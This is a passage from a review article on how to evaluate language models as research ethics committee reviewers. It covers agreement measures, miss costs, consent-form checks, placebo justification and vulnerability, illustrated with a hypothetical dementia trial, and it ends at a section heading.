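All of these scores depend on a rule for deciding whether two people, or a person and a model, have raised the same issue. Jin calls a match exact if fixing one problem would also fix the other, and partial if the two problems belong to the same family but differ in scope. Concerns that are only related in topic do not count. In the dementia trial, "participants may lose capacity during the study" and "the study needs a plan for participants who lose capacity" would match exactly. "The consent process needs more detail" would be a partial match at best, and a generous scorer could match it to almost any concern.

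Kim and colleagues show how much measured agreement depends on the rule for counting a match. They compared reviews of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*, by human referees and three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Together the models commented on the same part of the paper for 83.0 percent of the human criticisms, but they made the same criticism of that part for only 46.3 percent.

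Similar wording is an even weaker sign of agreement. "The plan for monitoring liver damage is adequate" and "the plan for monitoring liver damage is inadequate" differ by two letters but lead to opposite decisions. "Who decides for her in month twelve?" and "the protocol lacks provision for surrogate consent" share almost no words but raise nearly the same problem. Software that measures word overlap gets both pairs wrong. Comparing embeddings is also risky, because texts on the same topic tend to have similar embeddings whatever position they take.

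Researchers often use another language model to do the matching, since the number of pairs grows quickly. Kim and colleagues, who had 65,704 pairs, checked their matching model against 164 that people had labeled, found it was right on 92.7 percent, and adjusted the results for its errors. Such a check is essential. In Jin's study, most matching errors came from treating a broad concern as equivalent to a narrower one, which would make vague reviews score too high.

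An issue that only the model raised may still be valid. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26 percent of the models' criticisms had no human counterpart, but the scientists rated about 82 percent of those as correct. Counting them all as false alarms would have made the models look much worse than they were. A precision score doesn't mean much until someone has read the unmatched issues and judged whether they are valid.

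### Why a miss should cost more than a false alarm

If a model wrongly questions the dementia trial's insurance, a committee member spends a few minutes checking. If the model fails to notice that the trial has no plan for participants who lose the capacity to consent, and the committee relies on the model, people with dementia may stay in a study that they no longer understand and never agreed to continue. Systematic reviewers of scientific literature face a similar imbalance. According to the screening study, they usually catch an irrelevant paper when they later read the full text, but they lose any relevant paper that the model discards.

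A simple score makes the asymmetry explicit. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost c:

total cost = c × misses + false alarms

If one miss counts as much as c false alarms, Model A's 10 misses give it an error score of 10c. Model B's 4 misses and 9 false alarms give it a score of 4c + 9, which is lower whenever c is above 1.5. At c = 10, Model A scores 100 and Model B scores 49. Flagging all 100 applications would miss nothing and raise 90 false alarms, for a score of 90. Once c exceeds about 20, this score is lower than Model B's, and the committee would do better to scrutinize every application fully than to use the model to select which ones need it.

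Even scores that appear neutral imply a value for c, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the refused and approved groups, so with 10 refusals and 90 approvals, c is 9. For percent agreement, c is always 1. A committee could set c by asking its members how many needless queries they would accept to catch one more study they would refuse. Their answers will differ, so researchers should report the weighted error for a range of values of c.

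False alarms can delay worthwhile research, and a reviewer who has dismissed twenty of them may skim the next warning. The right value of c also depends on how the committee uses the model. A miss does less harm if members still read every application in full than if they read only the applications the model flags.

### Comparing the model with a left-out reviewer

Human reviewers disagree too much for perfect agreement to be a fair target. In Kim and colleagues' study, a single model raised 27.1 percent of a given referee's criticisms, while another human referee raised 25.8 percent. A fairer test is whether the model agrees with a panel as well as one of the panel's own members does.

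*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether a model agrees with a panel as well as the panel's own members do. Researchers remove one panel member, then measure how well that person's answer and the model's answer each match the remaining members' answers on every case. Suppose one member of a five-person panel is removed, and three of the remaining four want to refuse a study while one wants to approve it. If the model refuses and the removed member approves, the model matches 75 percent of the remaining members and the removed member matches 25 percent, so the model does better on that case. The researchers repeat this for every application and every member, then test whether the model does at least as well as each person, within a chosen margin. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the panel,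 after correcting for multiple tests. The method needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 cases.

The margin favors the model, on the grounds that human labels cost more. That is sensible for labeling restaurant reviews, but a margin of zero is easier to defend when the task is protecting research participants. Calderon and colleagues also suggest a pass mark above one half when the stakes are high.

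Their test requires the same people to rate the cases, which rarely happens across different committees. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The procedure draws three human answers for each case, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small margin. About 100 cases are often enough. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with its best prompt. None of the datasets concerned research ethics review.

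In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, so they advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. Agreement among ethics committee members on contested questions of risk may well be that low. A model can also pass if its answers match the majority's but not a minority's. If the only lay member of a panel regularly sees problems that the doctors miss, a model that agrees with the doctors will still do well.

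Existing exercises don't provide the data that either test needs. Both tests require at least three independent reviews of each of about 100 protocols, but the English committees described earlier produced 15 to 20 reviews of one protocol at a time. A single committee could supply the required reviews if its members recorded their views separately before meeting.

### Repeated runs and blinded raters

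The same model can give different answers to the same application, so one run is a sample of its behavior. Jin ran each configuration three times, and Hey and colleagues ran each model five times. Researchers should report the average and the spread rather than the best run. They also should not treat five reports on one protocol as evidence about five protocols, because repeating runs tests how stable the model is but not how it handles other protocols.

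Merging the findings from several runs produces a different system from a single run. If a model finds a given problem 60 percent of the time and the runs are independent, three merged runs will find it about 94 percent of the time. The merged list will also include the false alarms from all three runs. A test that reports recall from merged runs should also report precision from the same merged list.

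Changes that should not affect a model's verdict are also worth testing. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o chose the better of two answers and their order was then swapped, its verdicts were inconsistent for 58.3 percent of cases in one set and 50.7 percent in another. Anyone who uses a model to decide whether a human or an AI review is better should present each pair in both orders.

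Human raters may also be biased if they know that a report came from a model, either judging it more harshly or being impressed by its polish. They should therefore judge each issue without knowing its source. Even with names removed, the format of a report could easily identify a model. In Kim and colleagues' study, for example, the models presented each criticism as a claim followed by quoted evidence. An editor should put human and model reports into the same format without changing their substance. Kim and colleagues' three questions would suit ethics review: whether the criticism is correct, whether it matters, and whether the evidence supports it.

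### A test on 160 abstracts

*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) applied several of these statistics to a simpler kind of review. ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 160 abstracts from a research meeting at a children's hospital. Fourteen senior researchers divided the same abstracts among themselves, with two reading each one. The models and the researchers used the same seven criteria and a scale from 1 to 5.

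The study measured agreement on such scores with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the abstracts rather than from differences between raters or random error. The models agreed well with one another, with ICCs from 0.59 to 0.87. They agreed less with the human reviewers, especially on the more subjective criteria.

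| Criterion | ChatGPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Results | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Potential for engagement | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| General applicability | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The models' poor agreement with reviewers on the subjective criteria does not show that they cannot make judgments, because the human reviewers also agreed poorly with one another on those criteria. The reviewers' ICCs across all criteria ranged from 0.15 to 0.55, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well any model could have scored. The study's coefficients measure the reliability of an average of several ratings, which is higher than that of a single rating. If the average covers one model and two people, Claude's ICC of 0.55 for the overall score corresponds to about 0.29 for a single rating.

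Averages also hid disagreements about individual abstracts. Claude's overall scores differed from the human mean by an average of −0.02 points, but 95 percent of the differences for individual abstracts fell between −1.13 and 1.08 on a five-point scale. In ethics review, a model that was too strict with half the applications and too lenient with the rest could also have an average difference near zero.

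Agreement among the three models is not independent confirmation either, because they may share training data and habits. Kim and colleagues found far more overlap between AI reviewers than between human ones. A protocol's approval by three models is therefore less reassuring than its approval by three people.

### A specification for a sound test

A sound test of a model as an ethics reviewer would meet these requirements:

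- **Applications:** Use at least 100 complete applications, with enough refused or seriously flawed ones to give a usefully narrow interval for misses. Develop the prompts on a separate set.
- **Reference:** Obtain at least three independent human reviews of each application, and keep the individual answers as well as any consensus. Score factual errors, such as the missing lumbar puncture, separately from contested judgments.
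- **Plan:** Fix the main measure, the matching rule, the severity weights and the cost of a miss before running the model.
- **Decisions:** Publish the full table of counts, with sensitivity, specificity, kappa and 95% intervals. Include the scores of a model that always gives the commonest answer.
- **Issues:** Report recall for serious issues and for all issues, along with precision. Have people check a sample of the matches and judge every unmatched issue.
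- **Human comparison:** Score a left-out reviewer by the same rules as the model, and check whether the model neglects the concerns of lay members.
- **Runs:** Run the exact version of the model at least five times on each application, and report the spread.
- **Raters:** Hide the source of every report and put all reports into one format.
- **Pressure:** Test separately whether the model drops a valid objection when an applicant argues against it.

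## Checking consent forms and participant information sheets

Consent documents have more specific written requirements than most other parts of an application, so they are an obvious place to test a model. They also take up much of a committee's time. According to Bournemouth University's *Improving information for people taking part in clinical research* (2023), changes to participant information were the most common reason for a UK committee to give a provisional opinion.

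A reviewer must check whether a consent form contains the required elements, whether it matches the protocol, and whether a participant would understand it and feel free to refuse. Researchers have mostly tested models on extracting information from documents.

### A complete form that nobody should use

If the dementia trial's researchers added a paragraph on care and compensation after an injury, their form would have some text for every basic element the Common Rule requires. A model could then correctly mark every element as present, but the form would still be unfit for use.

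| Required element | Text in the revised form | What the rest of the application shows |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | One lumbar puncture | Two lumbar punctures |
| Benefits | The tablet slows memory loss | No study has shown this |
| Voluntary participation | Taking part is voluntary | The patient's own doctor does the recruiting |

Comparing the form with the protocol would reveal the missing lumbar puncture and probably the false claim of benefit. The problem with recruitment is harder to see because the sentence about voluntary participation does not contradict anything in the protocol. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *IRB Policy 15.1 Elements of Informed Consent* (2025) defines coercion as an overt and intentional threat of harm to obtain compliance. Nobody threatens the patients in this trial, so a model looking for coercion in that sense would find none. A patient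 might still agree because she depends on the doctor who is asking. *RESPECT*, a paper on a conversational system for consent, lists social pressure, deference to authority and the wish to appear a "model" participant among the influences that can compromise consent, and the wording of a form reveals little about any of them.

### Finding the required information

In the UK, checking that some of the required information is present is already a routine administrative job. The Health Research Authority's *Participant Information Quality Standards*, mandatory since December 2023, require British English, explained acronyms, a summary of the study, approved wording on data protection and several contact details, among other things. Ethics staff apply the standards when they validate an application, and their findings are included in the outcome of the committee's review. The summary must say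 how many times each study activity will take place. The dementia trial's form, which wrongly lists a single lumbar puncture, would appear to meet that requirement because it does give a number.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, a 2025 preprint, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot on these standards. The researchers asked the models 32 standard questions about the participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications. Two blinded reviewers assessed the answers.

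| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ChatGPT-4o | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated "very good" | 77.6% | 56.7% | 45.2% |
| Average processing time | 7.2 minutes | 13.6 minutes | 23.3 minutes |

Claude was also the most accurate, detected more departures from the guidance and hallucinated least, while Copilot hallucinated most. The abstract ranks the models on accuracy and hallucination but doesn't give rates, and the quality ratings can't replace them. An office that wants to rely on Claude needs to know how often it reports a missing section as present. The test also used only six applications, so one unusual information sheet would account for a sixth of it.

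Most of the 32 queries ask the model to confirm that a section exists and to copy it out. Eight quote standard wording on personal data and ask whether the sheet contains it. One query asks for the section that explains voluntary participation and the right to withdraw. None of the queries asks for a comparison with the protocol, so a model could answer all 32 correctly for the dementia trial without finding the second lumbar puncture.

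A newer model has done a similar search on published papers. In *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!*, Besançon and Isenberg (2026) examined 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of IEEE VIS, a data visualization conference. They recorded whether each paper involved human participants and whether its authors reported ethics approval, an approval number and informed consent. Each researcher coded one year's papers by hand, and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking answered the same questions. Of the 189 papers with human participants, 26 reported both approval and consent, and only six of those also gave an approval number.

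The papers from 2025 allow the fairer comparison, because the researchers ran the model only after the manual coding. Leaving aside partial and borderline cases, Besançon and Isenberg found 25 complete mismatches between the human and the model. The human was right in 14 and the model in 11, so a 2026 model and an expert made similar numbers of detected errors on this task. The count does not include any statement that both missed. Across the two years, the model sometimes found statements in images or acknowledgments that the human coder had overlooked, and sometimes misunderstood the wording.

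Some statements were unclear to any reader, such as one paper's statement that participants began "after giving IRB-approved consent", which leaves open whether a board had approved the whole study. Besançon and Isenberg also stress that a paper without an approval statement may describe a study that had approval. Conversely, a sentence in a consent form about the right to refuse doesn't show that patients can refuse comfortably.

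Models also differ over how much text counts as meeting a requirement. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, three models scored reports of randomized trials against CONSORT, a checklist of what such reports should contain. Average compliance was 80.8 percent when scored by ChatGPT-4o, 64.4 percent by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7 percent by Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores alone don't show which model was most accurate, and part of the gap may come from different thresholds for compliance. For example, a consent form that warns of "possible side effects" mentions risk, but a strict reader would want it to include the liver findings.

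### Reading restrictions and silences

A much larger but narrower test used real consent forms. Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, who worked at or with the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, describe it in *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (2026). The company's staff must establish what participants have agreed to before anyone reuses trial data. In the test, software retrieved passages from each form and passed them to GPT-4.1, which answered 21 questions, such as whether outside researchers may use the data. For most questions, the possible answers were yes, no and not mentioned. Experts who routinely do this work supplied the reference answers.

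The model answered 81.6 percent of questions correctly on an initial set of 438 forms. The team then tested it on 488 more forms in four batches and revised the prompts between batches. Accuracy rose from 84.0 percent in the first batch to 92.1 percent in the last, which contained 104 forms. The model took about 2 minutes per form, compared with 7 for manual review.

Across all 488 forms, 89.6 percent of answers were correct, but only 186 forms (38 percent) had all 21 answers right. If errors were independent, about 10 percent of forms would have none, so the errors were clustered in certain forms. All ten Norwegian forms had every answer right, compared with 1 of 15 Japanese forms and 6 of 51 from South Korea. A committee that reviews forms in several languages would need results for each language.

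The model was worst at finding unusual restrictions on reuse. Experts identified such wording in 108 forms, and the model found it in only 10. Its accuracy on that question was 71.1 percent, lower than the 77.9 percent a program would have scored by always answering "no restriction". Amugongo and colleagues point out that restrictions have no standard phrasing and that even human reviewers have difficulty identifying them. An ethics committee faces the same difficulty with unusual clauses, such as a sentence that limits a participant's right to withdraw.

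In 48.9 percent of the errors, the form did not mention the point in question, but the model inferred a permission or prohibition from other text and cited that text as evidence. For example, of the 67 forms that did not address sharing data with sponsors, affiliates or processors, the model correctly identified only 25. In ethics review, this kind of error could hide a missing element. If the dementia trial's original form asked patients to report side effects to the study doctor, a model might mistake that sentence for the required explanation of care after an injury. A hurried reader could easily accept the error because the quotation would be genuine.

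Part of the improvement between batches may reflect easier documents, since each batch contained different forms. The experts also compared the reference answers with the model's output while setting them, which could have increased agreement between the two. Accuracy fell to 59.6 percent in the final batch on whether researchers may use the data to study any medication. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a stronger model may do better when a form restricts a use or doesn't mention it, but an ethics office should test these two cases separately because a high average can hide errors on them.

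### Matching the form to the protocol

To catch the mismatch over lumbar punctures, a model has to extract the number from each document and compare the two. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested the extraction in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*. They used one fictional Japanese trial of the cancer drug trastuzumab, from training materials that Japan's health ministry publishes for ethics reviewers. They set up four custom versions of ChatGPT, each with instructions in Japanese for one task, and ran each ten times with GPT-4 and ten times with GPT-4o. One researcher compared all 80 outputs with the source documents.

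| Information extracted | GPT-4o: accurate runs | GPT-4: accurate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and background | 80% | 30% |
| Study design | 100% | 100% |
| Risks and benefits, from the protocol | 100% | 100% |
| Risks and benefits, from the consent form | 100% | 100% |

An output counted as accurate only if it matched the source completely and without error. The remaining outputs on aims and background were partially accurate, with minor discrepancies that did not change the meaning, so neither model got the main content wrong in any run. The gap between 80 and 30 percent is also less certain than it looks, since it comes from eight accurate runs against three. Wilson's method gives 95% intervals of about 49 to 94 percent and 11 to 60 percent. Every run also used the same protocol.

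The models scored perfectly on risks and benefits, but their instructions directed them to sections 16.3.1 and 16.3.2 of the protocol and section 6 of the consent form. The test therefore showed that they could copy information from a labeled section, but not whether they would find a risk described elsewhere. In the dementia trial, the protocol might mention the five cases of liver damage only in its account of earlier research, where a model directed to the section on risks would miss them.

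Fukataki and colleagues also rated both models' reproducibility as high on every task, meaning that at least eight of ten outputs matched the source fully or partially. GPT-4's outputs on aims and background met this threshold with three full matches and seven partial ones. A high rating shows that the outputs stayed close to the document, but they could still differ in what they left out.

The same study compared structured instructions with an ordinary prompt for GPT-4o to act as an ethics reviewer and extract the benefits to participants. With structured instructions, the model listed two benefits in all ten runs: closer follow-up with more detailed information, and more treatment options. With the ordinary prompt, it listed three to eight, with a mean of 5.3. The extra items included lower costs, better quality of life, compensation for health risks and protection of personal information.

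Several of these may not be benefits. Compensation makes up for an injury, and protecting someone's data prevents a harm that the study could cause. A committee using the longer list might think the trial offered patients more than it did. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of clearer wording, because only the structured instructions specified which sections to read. The study also scored the ordinary prompt's output only by the number and type of benefits listed and gave no accuracy rate for it.

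Fukataki and colleagues make clear that they tested extraction, not judgment, which they leave to later phases of their project. The model did not have to decide whether the risks were acceptable or the consent form adequate. The ministry's materials included mock committee reviews, but the researchers had no evidence that those reviews were correct and did not score the models against them. Only one person assessed the outputs, so the study could not measure how far two people would agree on which were accurate. The researchers had GPT-4o extract risks and benefits from both the protocol and the consent form, but did not test whether it could spot a difference between the two documents.

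Work on drafting consent forms suggests that comparing a form with its trial protocol needs its own test. *InformGen* (2025) describes a system that drafts consent forms from trial protocols, with people checking the results. The drafts followed 18 rules derived from US Food and Drug Administration guidelines almost perfectly, but their factual accuracy was between 80 and 95 percent. A draft could therefore contain every required element and still misstate what would happen in the trial.

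*RegCheck* (2026) comes closer to the comparison a committee needs. The tool compares a study's registration, which records the plan in advance, with the published paper. It quotes the two documents side by side and gives a verdict on each point. In one example, it flagged a change in the kidney function threshold for excluding patients, from 30 to 45 mL/min, and found that the drug, dose and schedule matched. Where the paper gave an ethics approval number but the registration did not, it returned "insufficient evidence".

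The same layout would suit a protocol and a consent form. The row for lumbar punctures would show the numbers two and one side by side, and a reviewer could check the quotations in seconds. An explicit verdict for missing information would also discourage guesses like the one GPT-4.1 made about data reuse. But a consent form should differ from its protocol in many places, because participants need shorter sentences and less detail. *RegCheck* lets experts decide whether a departure matters. An ethics version would have to do the same, and would be of little use if it flagged every simplification. Researchers could test this version by altering a few facts in accurate consent forms, then counting how many alterations it found and how many harmless rewordings it flagged.

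### Understanding the form and feeling free to refuse

Porter, the chair of a university ethics panel, describes in *Research Ethics* applications that concentrate almost entirely on making the permission paperwork watertight and neglect the "informed" part of consent. A model using a checklist could easily give these applications high scores for their paperwork.

Reading level is the easiest aspect of comprehension to automate. Many US boards ask for forms at an eighth-grade level, but research forms frequently exceed it by far, according to *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*. A common measure is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs:

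grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The readability formula does not measure meaning. "The tablet slows memory loss" scores 5.2, and "No study has shown that the tablet slows memory loss" scores 4.8. Both are below the eighth-grade target, but only one is true. A patient could easily understand the false statement and join the trial because of it.

More complete texts can also be harder to read. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, a small study at one center, compared consent texts for targeted therapies written by a language model with ones written by physicians. The model's texts covered the selected content more consistently, but they had higher reading grade levels and contained more unsupported inferences about individual patients. The study did not measure what patients understood.

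Most research on language models and consent concerns communication with patients, not review for a committee. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Eighteen dealt with patient education, ten with drafting consent documents and five with obtaining consent. Models also drafted consent documents in part of a test on seven ethics cases. In one randomized trial, patients with AI assistance understood the risks of a procedure better than patients whose physicians led the consent process. The trial is evidence that AI can help explain a procedure, but it does not show that a model can read a form and predict what people will misunderstand.

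None of the tests on consent documents described above compared the model's output with participants' own understanding. Researchers could assess that understanding with teach-back, in which people explain the study in their own words. *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) includes teach-back and comprehension assessment among seven uses of language models in consent. To test a model as a reviewer, researchers could ask it to mark the passages that readers are likely to misunderstand, then give the same forms to people who resemble the intended participants and measure the share of actual misunderstandings that the model had marked. For the dementia trial, those readers should include people with early dementia, and the researchers should question them again some weeks later, since the trial lasts 18 months.

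Voluntariness needs a different test because much of the evidence lies outside the form. Researchers could give a model two versions of the dementia application that differ only in who seeks consent, the patient's own doctor or a nurse with no part in the patient's care. If the model objected more strongly to the version with the doctor, it would at least have taken the recruitment plan into account, whereas equal warnings about pressure would be repeating a standard concern. Researchers would still have to ask patients, including those who declined, whether they felt able to refuse.

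## Judging risks, benefits and protections for vulnerable people

Even if the dementia trial's consent form described the liver findings and both lumbar punctures accurately, the committee would still have to decide whether researchers may ask people to take those risks. Three small studies put questions of this kind to language models available by early 2024, using short case descriptions.

### From a list of harms to a decision

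A committee starts by listing the possible harms, with the likelihood and severity of each. In the earlier study of the dementia tablet, 5 of 80 people, or about 6 percent, showed signs of liver damage. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 14 percent. The committee would also want to know whether those signs were blood results that soon returned to normal or the start of liver failure. The list includes harms that are not physical, since repeated memory tests can distress people who see their scores falling, and a leaked diagnosis could affect someone's job or insurance.

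The application may not mention every harm. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, cite the death of Ellen Roche in a trial at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators attributed her death partly to an inadequate review of the literature on the study drug's risks. A model that receives only the protocol could miss such a risk too, unless its training data or a search supplied the missing studies.

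Next, the committee asks how the researchers could reduce each harm without ruining the study. It then separates procedures that may benefit the participant from those done only for knowledge, which ethicists call component analysis. Otherwise, the possible benefit of a tablet could seem to justify five lumbar punctures done only for research as easily as two.

| Part of the dementia trial | Main harms | Ways to reduce them | What could justify the remaining risk |
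|---|---|---|---|
| New tablet | Liver damage | Regular blood tests; a rule for stopping the tablet | Possible benefit to the participant, and knowledge |
| Stopping the current medicine | Worse memory and daily functioning | Let participants keep taking it | Knowledge, if the trial cannot work otherwise |
| Two lumbar punctures | Headache; rarely, infection or bleeding | Blunt-tipped needles; one puncture instead of two | Knowledge only |

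Some ethicists object to sorting procedures by purpose, since the same scan can serve both a patient's care and the research. They would instead check whether each procedure's risks to the participant exceed its benefits to that participant and, if so, require the value of the knowledge to justify the excess risk. Both methods give the same result for the lumbar punctures.

US regulations for research with children already treat procedures separately. If a procedure offers a child no prospect of direct benefit, a committee can ordinarily approve it only when its risk is at most a minor increase over minimal risk. If the risk of such a procedure is above minimal, it must also be likely to yield important knowledge about the child's own condition. No equivalent federal rule covers adults with dementia, so the committee has to set its own risk limit for the lumbar punctures.

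The last step is to decide whether the remaining risks are justified. Multiplying likelihood by severity can help to rank the harms, but it can't determine how many participants' headaches a better understanding of dementia would justify. In *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) point out that the acceptable level of risk can vary with participants' culture, education and economic conditions, and with an institution's resources and tolerance for risk. This variation is one reason they want to fine-tune models on a committee's own decisions.

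### When a placebo arm is acceptable

Dementia worsens at different speeds in different people, and families may report an improvement after any new treatment. A trial without a placebo group could therefore make a useless tablet look effective. The ethical difficulty is that participants on placebo may go without a treatment that works.

Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should normally test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may use a placebo if no proven treatment exists. If one does exist, they may use a placebo only if they have compelling scientific reasons and if missing the proven treatment doesn't expose participants to an additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. Withholding a painkiller for a few hours from someone with a mild headache could meet the harm requirement, unlike withholding antibiotics for a week from someone with meningitis.

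The dementia trial is harder to judge. Existing medicines ease symptoms in some patients, though they do not stop the disease, and these patients may get worse if they stop taking them. Eighteen months is a long time to go without them, and a patient who loses the ability to live alone may not regain it. The researchers could avoid much of this risk by letting everyone keep their current medicine and giving them either the tablet or a placebo as well. They might reply that the current medicine would hide the tablet's effect, and the committee would then have to decide whether that reason was compelling.

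People who receive the new tablet also give up their medicine, so a reviewer who considers only the placebo group will miss the risk to the tablet group. A test question such as "Is the placebo justified?" encourages this mistake.

Ethicists also disagree about how strictly to limit the use of placebos. Those who favor wider use argue that comparing a new drug with an existing one can mislead, because two drugs that perform equally well may both have failed in that trial. Such comparisons also often need more participants. Opponents reply that a doctor should not recruit a patient into a study that offers less than ordinary care. Two reviewers could agree on all the facts about a placebo arm and still reach opposite conclusions, so a test should score a model's reasons as well as its verdict.

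### Vulnerability as a group and as a circumstance

Regulations mostly identify vulnerable participants by group. The Common Rule, for example, names children and prisoners, and an earlier version also named pregnant women. A list of groups is easy to apply and catches the obvious cases, but it treats everyone in a group alike. A retired judge with very early dementia may understand a trial better than a healthy but exhausted parent understands a study in an intensive care unit.

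Another approach is to judge vulnerability by each person's circumstances in a particular study. Someone may be vulnerable because she depends on the person recruiting her, needs the payment, or has to decide within minutes. In the dementia trial, the patient is vulnerable because of both her disease and her relationship with her own doctor. She needs both repeated checks of her capacity, in case she can no longer understand the study, and a recruiter other than her doctor, to reduce the pressure to please the doctor.

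A committee can protect people too little or exclude them needlessly. According to *Guidance for Research Ethics Committees (RECs) on reviewing research*, from Anglia Ruskin University in England, researchers frequently described ethics committees as unintentional barriers to the participation of refugees and asylum seekers. Excluding everyone likely to lose capacity would make the dementia trial easier to approve, but its results would reveal little about many of the people who might later take the tablet. The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable groups against the harms of including them.

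A test that gives a model credit for naming a vulnerable group doesn't show whether the model can recognize weak safeguards or the exclusion of a group for no good reason. Every model report on the "Sephora Kids" proposal called children vulnerable, but a model can do that without suggesting a protection that would work. A better test would include some studies with each of these flaws.

### Seven cases, four models

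Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research*, covered most of these topics in one study. They gave four language models seven validated case studies and asked about five matters:

- the eligibility criteria for participants
- participants' vulnerability
- the information that the consent form should disclose
- the balance of risk and benefit
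- the justification for using a placebo

They also asked each model to write a consent form for every case.

All four models answered every question, and their answers were similar on most points. With a single prompt, they did poorly in certain cases at identifying risks, suggesting ways to reduce them, and judging whether the placebo arm was suitable. Multiple prompts improved the output in all three areas. The study's abstract gives no scores, so "certain cases" could mean two of the seven cases or five of them. Porsdam Mann and colleagues summarize the results similarly, saying that each model found several ethical issues in each case but that there were key omissions.

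The weak areas are probably the ones where general knowledge of research ethics helps least. A model can list what a consent form should disclose without using many details of the study. But to judge a placebo arm, it has to work out which treatments exist for the condition and what would happen to patients without them. The models fell short on this task even though the question pointed them to the placebo, and they might well have done worse on an open question.

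The consent forms the models wrote had a similar weakness. Every form contained all the fundamental elements, but Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan found jargon, understated benefits and missing risks. Understating a benefit is the opposite of the dementia form's error, but it could also distort a patient's decision. The missing risks matter more for ethics review, because a model that omits a risk when writing a form may also fail to flag its absence when checking one. However, a model writing from a short case has to supply many of the risks from general medical knowledge, while a reviewer with the full protocol can look them up.

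### Did the follow-up prompts give the answer away?

The improvement with multiple prompts could mean that the models had the relevant knowledge but left some of it out of their first answers. It could also mean that the later questions contained the answers. For the dementia trial, "Could patients get worse after stopping their current medicine?" states the risk that the model is supposed to identify, whereas "Are there any other risks?" adds no information.

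In their article for the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan recommend breaking a complex task into steps and combining several "hyper-specific" prompts. Specific prompts are legitimate if somebody writes them before seeing the case. For example, a committee could ask of every drug trial, "Which proven treatments would participants go without, and for how long?" Specific prompts are a problem when a researcher knows what a weak answer is missing and writes the next prompt to draw it out. A committee using the model on a new application would not know what was missing, so it could not write that prompt.

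Researchers can check for this effect by asking the same follow-up question about sound studies. Suppose a model objects to 4 of 10 unacceptable placebo arms and 1 of 10 acceptable ones. After a follow-up, it objects to 9 of the unacceptable arms and 6 of the acceptable ones. Recall has risen from 40 to 90 percent, but the gap between the two objection rates is still 30 percentage points. The follow-up has made the model more likely to object but no better at telling acceptable arms from unacceptable ones. If the model had still objected to only one acceptable arm, the follow-up would have improved its ability to tell them apart.

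### Ten cases, three platforms

In 2024, the same two researchers published a second study, *Assessing the Decision-Making Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence Platforms as Institutional Review Board Members*, in the *Journal of Empirical Research on Human Research Ethics*. They gave ten case scenarios to ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. The cases covered how a committee is run as well as individual protocols.

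According to the American Dental Association's *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI*, a short news summary, the platforms effectively identified violations of good clinical practice, conflicts of interest, vulnerable populations and gaps in a committee's standard procedures. They also gave guidance on the criteria for expedited review. Hosseini and colleagues report similar strengths, but they also found that none of the platforms consistently addressed quorum, the minimum attendance a committee needs for a valid decision. The platforms' risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and their suggestions for monitoring research sites were poor.

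The two accounts differ on how the study scored the answers. The American Dental Association says the researchers analyzed the answers' accuracy against clinical practice guidelines, while Hosseini and colleagues write that the researchers did not evaluate the quality of the platforms' assessments. Both could be correct if the researchers checked whether an answer mentioned the right guideline but not how well it applied the guideline to the case. On either account, the results are better evidence that the platforms raised relevant topics than that they reached sound judgments.

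Mistakes about quorum are surprising because applying the rule takes little ethical judgment. The Common Rule states the requirement plainly, and a model with the regulation in its prompt should be able to apply it, so retrieval might fix this weakness fairly easily. Retrieval would help less with risk assessments, because the regulation requires risks to be "reasonable" without defining the word.

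Testing a model's guidance on expedited review also requires more than asking it to recite the criteria. A useful model would have to sort real applications into those that qualify and those that do not. If it sends a harmless survey to full review, the researchers lose some weeks. Classifying the dementia trial as minimal risk would be a much more serious mistake, because one person could then approve the trial without the full committee ever discussing the liver findings.

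### Eleven questions to an early ChatGPT

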